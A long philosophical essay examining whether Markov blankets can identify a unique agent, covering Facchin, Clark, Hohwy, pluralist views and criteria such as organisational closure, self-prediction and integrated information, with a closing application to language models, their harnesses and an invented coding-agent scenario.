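Defenders of blankets usually let explanatory interests decide which blanket marks the agent's boundary. Facchin thinks this is the wrong kind of criterion for settling what minds consist of. A researcher may be interested only in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, but it does not follow that the researcher's subjects think with the hippocampus alone. Likewise, an interest in the whole loop of brain, hand and paper does not make the paper part of anyone's mind.

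Facchin also doubts that the blankets in psychologists' models would be recognisable as boundaries. Depression is correlated with divorce, job loss and humiliation, so these variables may well appear in a network that describes a patient, and they could turn out to belong to the blanket of the patient's mental states. If blankets track the boundaries of minds, joblessness would then be part of the boundary of the patient's mind, which he finds unintelligible. A defender could reply that joblessness is the wrong sort of variable, and that a finer network would replace it with the conversations and letters through which it affects the patient. This is plausible, but to build the right network we already need to know roughly where the mind meets the world.

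Facchin supports the extended mind thesis and does not think that blankets refute it. He objects that they make the opposing view *vacuously* true. If a mind is by definition whatever lies inside its blanket, then including the paper in the mind just moves the blanket outward, and everything mental is still inside. The opposing view would therefore be true whether or not the pencil and paper were part of the mind.

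### When everything has a blanket

It may be too much to ask any theory to identify a unique agent, but a useful notion of an agent should at least exclude some things. Requiring a blanket seems to exclude very little. In the chain of seven variables, 24 of the 28 unbroken stretches have a blanket with something outside it. If all 28 are equally likely to be the agent, identifying it takes log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits of information. Learning that the agent has such a blanket provides log₂(28/24), or about 0.2 bits, and would provide none if all 28 stretches had one.

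The free-energy principle was supposed to narrow the choice of blankets, perhaps by counting a blanket as the boundary of a living or thinking system only if its inside minimises free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, would then count too. Its two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. In earlier work, Baltieri, one of those colleagues, and others showed that the mathematics of active inference fits the governor and engine. One could keep the condition and accept that a steam governor thinks, but few people would. Other researchers have applied blankets to the Earth's climate and to chemical reactions that enzymes speed up.

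Clark, who favours the free-energy principle, agrees that its vocabulary conveys little when applied this broadly. Some single-celled organisms may simply react to chemicals in ways that evolution has fixed. In his view, saying that such a cell predicts its surroundings is either false or shorthand for saying that its structure suits the environment it needs, roughly as the shape of a boat's hull "models" the sea.

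However, a property that everything has can still vary in amount or kind. Defining planets as things with mass would be pointless because every physical object around us has mass, but the amount of mass distinguishes planets from pebbles. Similarly, having a blanket might not distinguish an animal from a governor, but the generative model that best describes what happens behind the blanket might. The governor's model would need little more than the engine's speed, while an animal's would include things the animal has not yet encountered. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the argument's first premise, that being behind a blanket makes something an agent. Someone then has to say which differences between blanketed systems matter.

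### The pluralists' answer

Pluralists accept that the formalism gives many boundaries. Ramstead and colleagues argue against what they call essentialism, the view that cognition has one privileged boundary. Some researchers put that boundary around the brain, others around the active body, and others around a community with its tools and practices. Ramstead and colleagues think all these researchers are wrong to look for only one. Cells, organs, organisms, and organisms together with their surroundings each have their own blanket.

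They reject the "Equal Partner Principle" of the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, according to which explanations of cognition should never give the brain priority over the body and environment. In their view, the brain sometimes deserves priority, because which boundary matters most depends on what someone wants to explain. The boundary around the brain is probably the most useful for explaining an epileptic seizure, but explaining how a ship's crew finds its position may require a boundary around the people, charts and instruments.

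Ramstead and colleagues distinguish *ontological* pluralism, the claim that a cognitive system really has several boundaries, from *methodological* pluralism, the claim that researchers may privilege different boundaries for different purposes. Researchers' interests are supposed to determine only which boundary is most relevant, not which boundaries exist.

Influence travels both ways across a blanket, so Ramstead and colleagues see no contradiction in saying that the brain has its own boundary and also forms a larger system with the body and environment.

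Clark had reached a similar view two years earlier, in a reply to Hohwy, who had claimed that many supporters of embodied and extended cognition want to "obliterate" the blanket between mind and world. Clark answers that these supporters accept boundaries but reject the idea that there is a single, permanent one. He argues that the mathematics supports them, because in living things the blanket is neither unique nor stationary.

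Clark illustrates the role of the body with two experiments on reading. Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces, then timed them reading emotional sentences, such as one about a close friend going to hospital, and found that they read more slowly than usual. Neal and Chartrand used a gel that strengthened the feedback from facial movements and found the opposite effect. Clark concludes that the normal processing of such sentences involves loops that run through the face itself, not just through the brain's commands to it. That conclusion is fair, but the experiments don't determine where the boundary is. Signals from the face can affect the brain through the sensory states of a blanket around the brain, so we should expect the same results whether the boundary is narrow or wide.

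Clark's two claims are also independent. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly has a different boundary, but it could still have exactly one boundary at each moment. Only the claim that a system has several blankets *at the same time* supports the conclusion that the formalism gives no unique agent. The claim about change raises a different problem, which is to explain what makes the later blanket a boundary of the same creature.

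Another of the 35 commentaries rejects the demand for a single boundary. It argues that nobody should expect a general theory of agenthood to provide one, and that needing auxiliary assumptions to draw boundaries does not make them arbitrary or merely instrumental. Similarly, a theory of planets explains what makes something a planet, leaves the counting to astronomers, and is no worse for allowing eight around one star. A theory of planets must still exclude pebbles, though, so this defence answers the complaint that blankets yield several agents but not the complaint that they yield far too many.

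### Many real boundaries, or no fact of the matter

Facchin suspects that pluralism is incompatible with realism. On an ordinary understanding, something is objective if it does not depend on anyone's mind. Explanatory interests do depend on minds, so if they determine which blanket a system has, then blankets are not objective, and biological systems do not in any sense draw their own boundaries.

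The objection would succeed if interests *created* blankets, but perhaps they only select among blankets that exist anyway. Compare river catchments, where the catchment of a point on a river is all the land that drains to that point. A field may belong to the catchment of a brook, of the river that the brook joins, and of the estuary. An engineer designing a small bridge cares about the first, and a port authority about the last. The field has no unique catchment, but each of these catchments is a real feature of the landscape and would exist even if there were no engineers.

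A blanket, like a catchment, depends on both a choice and the facts. Once someone has chosen the variables and the internal states, the facts determine whether a given set screens off those states from the other variables, whatever the reason for asking. A realist about blankets can therefore accept that there are many. Facchin considers a position of this kind, which he attributes to Ramstead and colleagues, and does not claim it is incoherent.

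The comparison with catchments also has limits. Two catchments are ordinarily either nested or separate, so it is natural to think of them as levels of a single system, but blankets can partially overlap, like those around neighbouring stretches of a chain. Hydrologists also agree that they are measuring where water flows, while two modellers may describe the same tissue with different variables and find different blankets. Both sets of blankets can be real features of the tissue under the two descriptions, but "the tissue has a blanket here" is then incomplete until someone specifies the description.

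A pluralist who stays a realist cannot be neutral about the extended mind. Ramstead and colleagues present their view as a compromise between the extended mind thesis and its denial, but the thesis requires only that the machinery of thought *sometimes* includes things outside the body. It is therefore true if a person with pencil and paper is a cognitive system in addition to the smaller one inside the person's skull, but it gets no support if the larger system has a blanket and does no thinking. The existence of both blankets does not settle whether the larger system thinks. Clark, by contrast, claims that considerations about blankets favour the thesis.

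Realism about blankets also does not entail realism about agents. One can consistently be a realist about both by holding that every blanket marks an agent, but then the left half of a cell is an agent, and the fourth variable of a seven-variable chain is inside twelve agents. Few pluralists would want this. Ramstead and colleagues list cells, organs, skin and the niches that organisms construct as boundaries, but not halves of cells or organs.

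Pluralists count cells and organisms as agents but not their halves, and the mathematics of Markov blankets does not justify this exclusion. Ramstead and colleagues require the conditional independence to be "robust enough", but the blanket around half a cell can be as robust as the blanket around the whole. They could say instead that nobody has an explanatory interest in half-cells. But if that were the only reason to exclude half-cells, a biologist would create new agents by taking an interest in them. A pluralist who is a realist about agents therefore needs a property that cells and organisms have and their halves lack, whether or not anyone studies them.

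## Criteria for ranking one blanket above the others

Researchers have proposed several properties that might distinguish cells and organisms from their halves, though not always for that purpose. To identify a unique agent, a property must select exactly one of several overlapping boundaries. A property might instead set a threshold that many overlapping systems pass, or it might only grade them, with no fixed point at which agency begins.

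Four cases illustrate the difference. The first is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from one movable beam, and the second is a cell living in a body. The third comes from a 1998 thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease, relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum. The fourth is a honeybee colony, which has tens of thousands of workers and can last for years, although each worker lives for about six weeks in summer.

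### Evidence for one's own existence

Hohwy's case for a privileged blanket starts from the philosopher Carl Hempel's idea of a *self-evidencing* explanation, in which the thing explained is also the evidence for the explanation. If you see a footprint in the snow outside your window and conclude that a burglar has been there, the burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), Hohwy applies this idea to the brain, whose model explains its sensory input and is supported by that same input. If a neighbour suggests that a hoaxer made the footprint, you can't answer by appealing to the burglar, because the footprint was your only reason to believe in one. Similarly, the brain has no evidence about the causes of its input except more input. Hohwy calls the limit of this circle an evidentiary boundary. In *How to Entrain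 Your Evil Demon* (2017), he describes the boundary as a Markov blanket and holds that it defines the borders of the agent.

Otto and his notebook together could also have such a boundary, so Hohwy needs a reason to prefer a narrower one. In the 2016 paper, he argues that a system has to minimise prediction error on average and over the long run, because the states a creature tends to occupy determine what counts as surprising for it. A hunter and a gun may together reduce prediction error during the short time it takes to shoot a tiger, but Hohwy thinks that over the long run the model that provides evidence for itself is most likely "just the traditional, un-extended biological organism". He offers no calculation to support this, and the 2017 paper refers back to the 2016 paper on where to place the blanket.

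The criterion also supports a boundary narrower than the organism's. In the same paper, Hohwy includes only the brain and the states of the sense organs. The rest of the body is outside, because the brain has to model how an arm affects the senses, just as it has to model a phone. He then suggests that this "neurocentric mind" is what best minimises prediction error in the long run. Otto's liver is part of the organism but falls outside this narrower boundary.

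Hohwy also argues that Otto's beliefs about the notebook explain its special role, so it need not be part of his mind. For Otto, intending to go to the museum amounts to predicting the sensations of being there. He has learned that actions involving the notebook tend to make such predictions come true, so he trusts what he reads in it about as much as other people trust their memories. If the notebook were part of his mind, there would be two overlapping agents, which Hohwy finds unattractive though not inconceivable.

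Clark replies that a part can help a system persist without predicting anything. Some birds swallow stones that grind up their food, and a spider's web is outside the spider but belongs to the system that catches the flies. He also thinks a fixed boundary is hard to defend over the long run, since no single blanket lasts through the life of a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly.

A technical problem may be more serious. Bayesian evidence ranks models of the *same* data, but Otto's brain, Otto's body, and Otto with his notebook all have different sensory states. Comparing their average surprise doesn't help, because it favours systems whose sensory states vary little. A pebble at the bottom of a lake might have a sensor that reads "normal" 99 per cent of the time, and a lizard might have one that reads "normal" 80 per cent of the time. If each model has the probability right, the average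 surprise is 0.06 nats for the pebble and 0.50 for the lizard.

One could instead favour the blanket that lasts longest. Otto outlives his notebooks and a body outlives most of its cells, so this criterion would rank Otto and the body higher, which seems right. But it would also rank a bee colony above a bee, and the bees' lineage above the colony.

Hohwy's later work suggests that agency comes in degrees. In *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy (2026) takes being a human agent to consist in actively seeking sensory evidence for one's model of oneself and the world. According to the book's abstract, agents self-evidence more as they explain more. Otto could then be an agent to a high degree and his cells to a low one.

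### Choosing actions by their expected results

Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish *mere* from *adaptive* active inference, and illustrate the mere kind with two pendulum clocks on a shared beam. Each pendulum moves the beam slightly, which moves the other pendulum, and eventually the two swing in synchrony, so one can describe each as inferring the other. If the beam can't move, they never synchronise. Even in this simple system, authors disagree about where the blanket is. Kirchhoff and colleagues take the beam to be the blanket between the clocks, while Hohwy's 2017 paper gives each clock its own blanket.

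A system engages in *adaptive* active inference if it has a generative model of what would follow from each of its possible actions and selects the action with the lowest expected free energy. Roughly, this is the action whose results would be least surprising and would leave the least uncertainty. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe an animal that cannot swim standing near a river. Suppose that its model gives being dry a probability of 0.99 and being in the water 0.01, so that their surprises are 0.01 and 4.6. If walking along the bank carries a 5 per cent risk of falling in, the expected surprise is about 0.24. Staying well away, with a risk of 0.1 per cent, brings it down to about 0.015. The animal can compare the two without ever having fallen in. (Uncertainty matters too: an animal with no expectations about water would have a reason to jump in and find out.)

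The clocks fail this test because they have no alternatives to compare. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that would pass because they could jump from beam to beam, looking for beams whose small movements revealed another pendulum. Otto passes easily. The cell is a harder case. Kirchhoff and colleagues reason that anything that keeps its internal conditions within bounds must have a model that extends into the future, but Clark thinks that a single-celled organism following a chemical gradient may simply react. The colony plausibly passes, since a swarm looking for a home sends scouts to several sites and settles on one after they return with competing reports. Each scout probably passes too.

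Adaptive active inference is therefore a threshold, and Kirchhoff and colleagues do not present it as a way to rank blankets. They also think an organism's boundary can include parts of the environment, such as the air bubbles that an insect called the water boatman traps with its abdominal hairs to breathe underwater.

One of their arguments for excluding the clocks seems weak. They say that a pendulum is "enslaved" by the here and now because its next state depends only on its present one. But an animal's memories are also part of its present state, and in Friston's equations every rate of change depends on present states. The distinction is better based on whether a system's present states encode the results of possible actions.

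A more important problem is that the threshold hardly constrains where the boundary lies. All of Otto except his left foot has a Markov blanket and contains everything he uses to weigh his actions, so it meets the threshold. So does Otto together with his left shoe. Kirchhoff and colleagues also mention the sea squirt, which eats its own brain once it has attached to a suitable spot. It presumably stops planning then, but nobody would say that its boundary has moved.

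### Systems that produce themselves

A heating controller that forecasts the weather and picks the cheapest schedule would also count as choosing by expected results. But organisational closure excludes such a device, because it does not build or repair itself and its owner chose the temperature. The idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called living systems *autopoietic*, or self-producing. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path* (2022), give two conditions for autopoiesis. The processes in a network must regenerate the relations among themselves, and the network must stand out as a distinct unit from the chemistry around it.

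In a much simplified cell, enzymes make lipids, the lipids form a membrane, and the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting away. Food is outside this loop because the loop doesn't make it, and waste is outside because the loop doesn't need it. The left half of the cell can't sustain the loop on its own, because if we cut it off, its membrane is open on one side and its enzymes escape. Sustaining the loop is therefore a property that cells have and their halves lack, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

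Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, worry that the free-energy principle applies to pebbles as well as organisms. They propose supplementing it with *precarious* operational closure, a stricter form of closure. A process is precarious if it would run down without the others in its network, whereas a pebble persists without such upkeep.

It's less clear that Markov blankets and closure belong together. Kirchhoff and colleagues claimed in 2018 that a blanket gives closure a statistical formulation. Di Paolo and colleagues regard this as a conflation, because a blanket describes which variables are independent and closure describes which processes produce which others. The clocks' beam, for example, screens off one clock from the other, but neither clock produces it.

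Di Paolo and colleagues find a precedent for Friston's argument in the work of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. In 1962, Ashby proposed taking any large system that has settled into equilibrium, splitting it in two, and calling one part "organism" and the other "environment". The organism will then look remarkably good at surviving the environment's disturbances. It is unclear whether such a split reflects a real boundary or only the observer's choice, and Di Paolo and colleagues see the same ambiguity in Friston. They also object that Friston's steady state does not change, while a developing organism can change which variables matter and even which laws govern them. They do not claim to have proved that the free-energy principle could never accommodate such changes.

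Closure has its own problem, because the loop can extend far beyond the organism. We can draw an arrow from each process to every process that depends on it, and group two processes together if the arrows lead from each to the other. This puts every process into exactly one group, so the rule could select a unique boundary, but that boundary would not be Otto's skin. The rule correctly groups his heart with his other cells, since the cells need his blood supply and his heart needs its cells, but the group also includes processes outside him. Bees need flowers, and many flowers need bees. Animals need the oxygen that plants release, and plants need carbon dioxide, much of it from animals and microbes. The largest group could well be the biosphere. If we count the smaller loops too, cells, bees and colonies all qualify, and closure becomes another threshold that many systems pass.

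A defender could count only dependencies whose loss would stop a process quickly. A colony can live on stored honey for months without flowers, but a brain cell survives only minutes without a blood supply. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the choice of blanket depend on the time limit. The loops inside a single cell would count under a limit of a few seconds, the body under a limit of several minutes, and the colony and its flowers under a limit of many months.

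Otto's notebook also tests the criterion. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio define closure in terms of *constraints* instead of processes. A constraint is a structure, such as an enzyme or a blood vessel, that channels a process without getting used up. The notebook channels Otto's walk through town without getting used up, and it may even guide him to the shop where he buys its replacement. Precariousness seems to exclude the notebook, since it can last for decades in a drawer without Otto. But Otto's teeth are clearly part of him, even though tooth enamel also outlasts its owner and the body doesn't renew it.

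López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, treat closure as the starting point for agency and add further conditions. They note that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions. Citing the philosopher Kathryn Nave, they argue that such descriptions cannot identify which systems produce their own boundaries, so they demote Markov blankets and active inference to "derived modeling tools". They distinguish four conditions:

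| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | regenerates the constraints that make it up |
| Goal-directedness | maintains the conditions it needs to stay viable |
| Agency | adjusts its exchanges with the environment in anticipation of possible futures |
| Open-endedness | rebuilds the variables and norms that define its viability |

Agency in this sense combines closure with something close to adaptive active inference. López-Díaz and Gershenson derive the conditions from diagrams of how a system is organised. They order these diagrams by deleting relations from the richest one. This gives only a partial order, because two systems that lack different relations may have no ranking between them. The theory is therefore not designed to pick out a single highest-ranked system.

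The answer may also depend on which version of closure one adopts. *Genealogies of organizational closure*, by Rubin, Roli and colleagues, describes a diverse range of related accounts, whereas López-Díaz and Gershenson treat three of the main ones as converging on the same property.

### Tight screening and self-prediction

One could instead rank blankets by how well they screen off the inside from the outside, and treat the one with the least leakage as the agent's boundary. This criterion cannot rank exact blankets, because none of them leak, so the 24 blankets in the chain of seven variables all tie. For approximate blankets, the ranking depends on whether leakage is measured in total or per unit of surface area, and nobody seems to have measured either for the cells of a body and the body itself.

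Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look at the inside instead. They propose that individuals are aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. If S is the state of a candidate, their basic measure is the mutual information

I(Sₜ ; Sₜ₊₁)

which is how many bits the candidate's present state reveals about its next one.

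Take three switches that are each on or off, with random starting positions for A and B. At every step, A and B swap positions and C copies A:

Aₜ₊₁ = Bₜ, Bₜ₊₁ = Aₜ, Cₜ₊₁ = Aₜ

Someone who sees only A learns nothing about A's next position and scores 0 bits. Someone who sees A and B knows where both will be next and scores 2 bits. The measure identifies a pair that can't be found from either switch alone, as one would want for a body made of cells. But B also copies A at every step, so after the first step C always matches B. A and C together therefore also score 2 bits, as do all three switches, even though C affects nothing.

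Adding variables to a candidate cannot lower this score, because extra information cannot reduce how much can be predicted. The largest possible candidate, the whole universe, therefore always has the highest score or ties for it. Dividing the score by the number of variables would favour things that never change, such as pebbles.

Krakauer and colleagues also have a version that counts only information the environment does not already supply. Oddly, this version halves the individuality score of switches A and B, from 2 bits to 1, just because C copies B and so already supplies half of the pair's information.

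Krakauer and colleagues intend individuality to come in degrees and to occur at several nested levels, so these objections are less serious than they would be for a rule meant to find a single individual. A colony can count as an individual because its comb, stores and queen carry information for much longer than a worker lives, and its workers can still count as individuals. Including the notebook raises Otto's basic score because its pages will contain nearly the same words tomorrow, and including a gravestone would raise it for the same reason.

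### The most economical description

Beck and Ramstead's detection algorithm chooses among partitions by Occam's razor. Methods of this kind generally add the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data given that model, and prefer the partition with the smallest total.

Suppose a recording of each clock takes 10,000 bits. While the clocks swing independently, the two recordings take 20,000 bits. Once they swing in synchrony, the second recording can be predicted from the first, apart from small deviations. If the deviations take 2,000 bits and the rule that links the clocks takes 100, the total falls to 12,100. A model that treats the clocks as one object now takes fewer bits than a model that treats them as two. Treating the clocks as one object seems fair, but by the same reasoning a column of soldiers becomes one object when it starts to march in step.

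Apart from ties, the method selects one partition for a given recording, but which one can depend on the amount of data. Suppose that a model that describes each bee separately takes a million more bits to specify than one that describes the colony as a unit, but saves 100 bits for every minute of recording. The separate description becomes shorter overall after 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Someone who watched the hive for three days should therefore conclude that there is one object, and someone who watched for a month that there are thousands, even though the bees behaved the same way throughout.

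With enough data, the answer often stops changing for a given list of variables and class of models, but somebody has to choose those variables and models. A long record of the temperature in the hive might never favour a model with separate bees, while a record of every bee's path might favour one almost at once. This dependence need not trouble Beck and Ramstead, who want only prediction and compression, but it matters to someone who wants to know how many agents are in the hive.

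### Integrated information and its exclusion rule

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, has an explicit rule for choosing among overlapping systems. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026), the theory starts from the properties that every experience seems to have and infers what a conscious physical system must be like. To measure integrated information, one calculates how much a system's state reveals about its past and future, then cuts the system into parts by replacing the influences between them with random noise. Integrated information is the amount that the whole reveals beyond what the separated parts do. The theory's measure, Φ, is based on the cut that reduces this information least.

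The three switches show how this differs from self-prediction. Cutting the influence of B on A makes A unpredictable, and cutting the influence of A on B makes B unpredictable, so the pair is integrated. C influences nothing, so cutting its influence on the others does no damage, and Φ is zero both for all three switches together and for A and C as a pair. Of the three candidates that tied at 2 bits when we only observed the switches, intervention leaves only the pair of A and B.

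In most real systems, many overlapping candidates have some integrated information. Under Tononi's exclusion rule, only the overlapping candidate with the most integrated information counts as conscious. The rule comes from an axiom that experience is definite, meaning that a person has one particular experience, not several overlapping ones with slightly more or less in them.

Choosing the candidate with the highest Φ selects one boundary from each set of overlapping candidates, apart from exact ties, but it has strange consequences. Suppose that each bee in a colony of thousands has a Φ of 10 and the colony has a Φ of 9, so that each bee is a separate subject. If the bees begin to exchange slightly more signals and the colony's Φ rises to 11, the colony becomes the only subject, although hardly anything has changed inside any bee. Tononi and his collaborators accept such consequences for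 consciousness. They would be harder to accept for agency, because each bee would still find flowers and fly home.

The rule probably also puts an agent's boundary in the wrong place. Tononi and his collaborators expect the maximum of integrated information in a human to lie within part of the brain. That would exclude Otto's notebook, but also his hands. It could be the right boundary for what is conscious, but it is a poor one for the agent who walked to the museum.

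No one can apply the rule directly to most real systems either, because there are too many subsets to compare. A system of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 candidate subsets, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰ for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and each subset can be cut in many ways. Kearney also mentions inconsistencies among the proposed versions of Φ. Different versions could select different boundaries.

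Kearney sees a mathematical link between this theory and the free-energy principle. He derives the theory's basic measures from a principle for choosing the least committal probabilities over a system's possible histories, and notes that under certain dynamics active inference is dual to the same kind of inference. He also cites an experiment on cultured neurons in which Φ and a measure of surprise had a correlation of 0.879. These results make it more plausible that the two theories' measures are related, but they do not give defenders of blankets an exclusion rule. A bee and its colony can both have a well-defined surprise, and a link between two quantities is no reason to ignore every system except the one with the highest value.

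### What the blanket contributes

Of these criteria, only tightness of screening ranks blankets by a property of the blankets themselves, and it can't rank one exact blanket above another. Organisational closure, self-prediction and integrated information are defined without mentioning blankets, so their rankings would be the same without them. Adaptive active inference needs some way to tell a system's inputs from its outputs. The blanket's sensory and active states provide one, but others would also work. Hohwy's criterion and Beck and Ramstead's do use blankets, but every candidate they compare has one, so the ranking has to come from long-run prediction error or the number of bits.

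Markov blankets are more useful once another criterion has determined which states are internal. If we use closure to select a cell's network of processes as the internal states, their Markov boundary identifies the neighbouring variables that mediate between the network and everything else. But the same procedure would work as well for half the network, or for a person's body without the left foot, so it can't justify the choice of internal states.

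The exclusion rule can also be separated from integrated information. Any graded measure, such as self-prediction per variable or the speed at which a process fails when its loop breaks, can be made to select one blanket by adding the rule that only the maximum counts. The uniqueness would then come from the added rule, which would need its own justification. Tononi's justification is that experiences don't overlap, but agents seem to. When a director signs a contract for a company, both the director and the company have acted.

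The table applies the criteria to the four cases. Most entries rest on the definitions and a few plausible assumptions, because nobody has calculated these quantities for a real colony or a person with a notebook.

| Criterion | Two clocks | Cell in a body | Otto and notebook | Honeybee colony | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run evidence | unclear; low surprise favours both clocks | the body, if lasting longer counts | Otto, or only his brain and senses | the colony, if lasting longer counts | intended to select; may only grade |
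| Adaptive active inference | neither passes | the body passes; the cell is disputed | Otto passes with or without the notebook | colony and bees plausibly pass | threshold |
| Organisational closure | neither passes | both pass | Otto passes; the notebook is doubtful | colony and bees pass | threshold, unless a time limit selects |
| Tight screening | depends on where the blanket is | not measured | not measured | not measured | grades; exact blankets tie |
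| Self-prediction | each scores well; the pair at least as well | the body scores at least as high | higher with the notebook | the colony scores at least as high | grades |
| Economical description | two objects, then one after they synchronise | depends on the data | depends on the data | bees or colony, depending on the length of the recording | selects one partition per recording |
| Exclusion rule | not calculated | probably part of the brain | probably part of Otto's brain | whichever has the higher Φ, bees or colony | selects one of any overlapping set |

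## Blankets around a model, its harness and a human-AI team

A language model depends on written notes even more than Otto does, because it retains nothing from one call to the next. The harness has to supply, as text, whatever the model needs from earlier in a task. One can therefore draw a boundary around the weights, a single call, the model and its harness, or all of these plus the user. Engineers know enough about how such systems work to say which variables belong to each blanket.

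Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to diagnose and fix a failing checkout test. The harness assembles a context, and the model generates an output from it. If the output contains a tool call, such as one to rerun the test, the harness executes the call and puts the result into the next context. Otherwise, the harness sends the output to the developer as a reply.

| Variable | Example | Depends directly on |
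|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers the model learned | training |
| Context | instructions, notes, the latest test report | memory, messages, tool results |
| Output | "run the checkout test again" | context, weights |
| Memory | a note that a function has a new name | earlier memory, contexts, outputs |
| Tool call | the command that the harness runs | output |
| Tool result | the test report | outside world, tool call |
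| Developer's message | "the test fails on Mondays" | developer |
| Reply | "I found the cause" | output |
| Developer | what the developer knows and wants | replies, outside world |
| Outside world | repository, test server, other people | tool calls, the developer's own actions |

The scenario is invented, and the blankets below come from applying Pearl's rule (parents, children and children's other parents) to this table.

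### The weights

The agent's weights stay fixed while it is working. A variable that can take only one value is independent of every other variable, so its Markov boundary is the empty set. Frozen weights therefore meet the definition trivially, but they can't serve as internal states under the free-energy principle. Internal states are supposed to encode beliefs that shift as the sensory states change, and frozen weights are the same whatever text arrives. They are more like the parameters of a generative model, which help determine what a system infers but don't perform the inference.

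An outsider who doesn't know which weights a company is running can treat them as an unknown variable. The outputs are the children of the weights, and the contexts are the other parents of those outputs. The blanket of the weights therefore contains every context and output in every running copy of the model, plus the training run if the network has a variable for it. If 1,000 copies make 50 calls each, the contexts and outputs amount to 100,000 variables, spread across the projects of unrelated developers.

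The copies' behaviour is correlated for an outsider who doesn't know which version of the model they run. Suppose the company has deployed version A or version B with equal probability. Given a failing test, version A starts by reading the test 90 per cent of the time, and version B 60 per cent. The probability that any one copy will do so is 0.75. If one copy does, the probability of version A rises to 0.6, and the probability that a second copy will do the same rises to 0.78, although neither copy has influenced the other. Someone who knows the version learns nothing about the second copy from the first. So the boundary of the weights can grow from no variables to 100,000 just because an observer knows less, which fits Bruineberg and colleagues' Pearl blankets much better than their Friston blankets.

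During training, the weights do change. One step in its simplest form is

w(next) = w − η × g(w, b)

where b is a batch of training text, g is the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take the weights at every step as the internal states. The batches then screen them off from the people who wrote the text, since someone who has every batch learns nothing more about the writers from the weights. The batches are sensory states. If they come from a fixed collection, there are no active states, because nothing about the weights affects which text comes next. Reinforcement learning supplies some. A model in training might write a patch, run a test and receive a reward if the test passes. Its outputs are then active states, and the test reports and rewards are sensory.

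*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) similarly represents a learning agent as an automaton that runs inside its own environment, with its parameters as the internal state and the learning rule as the way that state changes. It defines a region's boundary as whatever one needs to know, besides the region itself, to work out the region's future. This boundary usually grows as one predicts further ahead. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn black or white according to their neighbours, a cell's colour one step ahead depends on the eight cells around it, but two steps ahead it depends on 24. In the same way, computing the agent's next weights takes one batch of data, but computing its weights a month ahead takes a month of batches. This kind of boundary includes only what affects the inside, whereas a Markov blanket also includes what the inside affects.

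When most people still used language models as chatbots, *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) described a wider loop, in which a model's outputs are the active states of a Markov blanket and the web text that ends up in training data is the sensory states. Outputs reach that text directly when people publish them, and indirectly when users carry out a plan the model wrote or pick up an idea from it. At the time, the loop was open or at best very slow, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of the previous one mostly did not feed back into the new one's training. Closing the loop would also require successive models to be similar enough for each to "self-identify" with the next. The boundary in *Predictive Minds* therefore encloses a lineage of models, not any one set of weights.

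The same paper says that a model's output becomes part of its own "sensory" state, because each word it generates joins the text from which it predicts the next. It compares this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. The output does become part of a sensory state, but that state is the context of one call instead of the training data, so it belongs to a different blanket.

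### A single call

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, a 2026 paper on agent design, defines a language model as a random function. The function maps a prompt to a probability distribution over outputs, and a response is a sample from that distribution. Between prompt and response, the network computes many intermediate numbers called activations. If we treat the activations as the internal states and the weights as known, the blanket consists of the context and the output.

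This blanket separates inside from outside more completely than the surface of a cell does. The model generates its output piece by piece, and the activations at each point depend only on the context and the pieces generated so far. Someone with the weights, the context and the output could in principle recompute every activation, so the activations add no information about the developer or the repository once the blanket is known.

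The same determinism means that the boundary may not be unique. If the harness saves an exact copy of the context in a log, the log screens off the activations just as well as the context does. The activations then have two Markov boundaries, as X4 did when the modeller recorded X3 in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Software often makes exact copies, so cases like this are common.

A single call is harder to treat as something that persists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model as a function from text to text with no persistent state. After the call ends, the agent can use its activations only to avoid computing the same numbers again. A call reads a context and produces an output, which looks like perception followed by action. But it ends before a test report can come back, so the only effects of its output that can reach it are those on its own text.

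### The model and its harness

The *Guide* compares the harness to an operating system that gives the model a body, with memory, tools and a scheduler. If the boundary includes the harness, the contexts, activations, outputs and memory are all internal states. The developer's messages and the tool results are sensory states, and the replies and tool calls are active states. This fits Friston's four kinds of state quite well. The test server affects the agent's memory only through a test report, and the memory affects the server only through a command. A report may also depend on the command that prompted it, which Friston's rules allow.

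Widening the boundary changes how some variables are classified. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a system in which the model chooses both ordinary tool calls and actions on its own context, such as archiving a block of text or reading it again. If the boundary is drawn around a single model call, an instruction to archive text is part of the output and so an active state. If the boundary contains both the model and the harness, the same instruction is an internal state, because it moves text within the system and has no effect outside it.

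In the same system, even where a tool result enters can be a matter of choice. The harness may reject a new result when the context is nearly full. Whether the result enters then depends on how full the context already was, so an internal state affects an apparently sensory one, which Friston's rules forbid. This can be fixed by counting the result the tool sends as sensory and the result the harness admits as internal.

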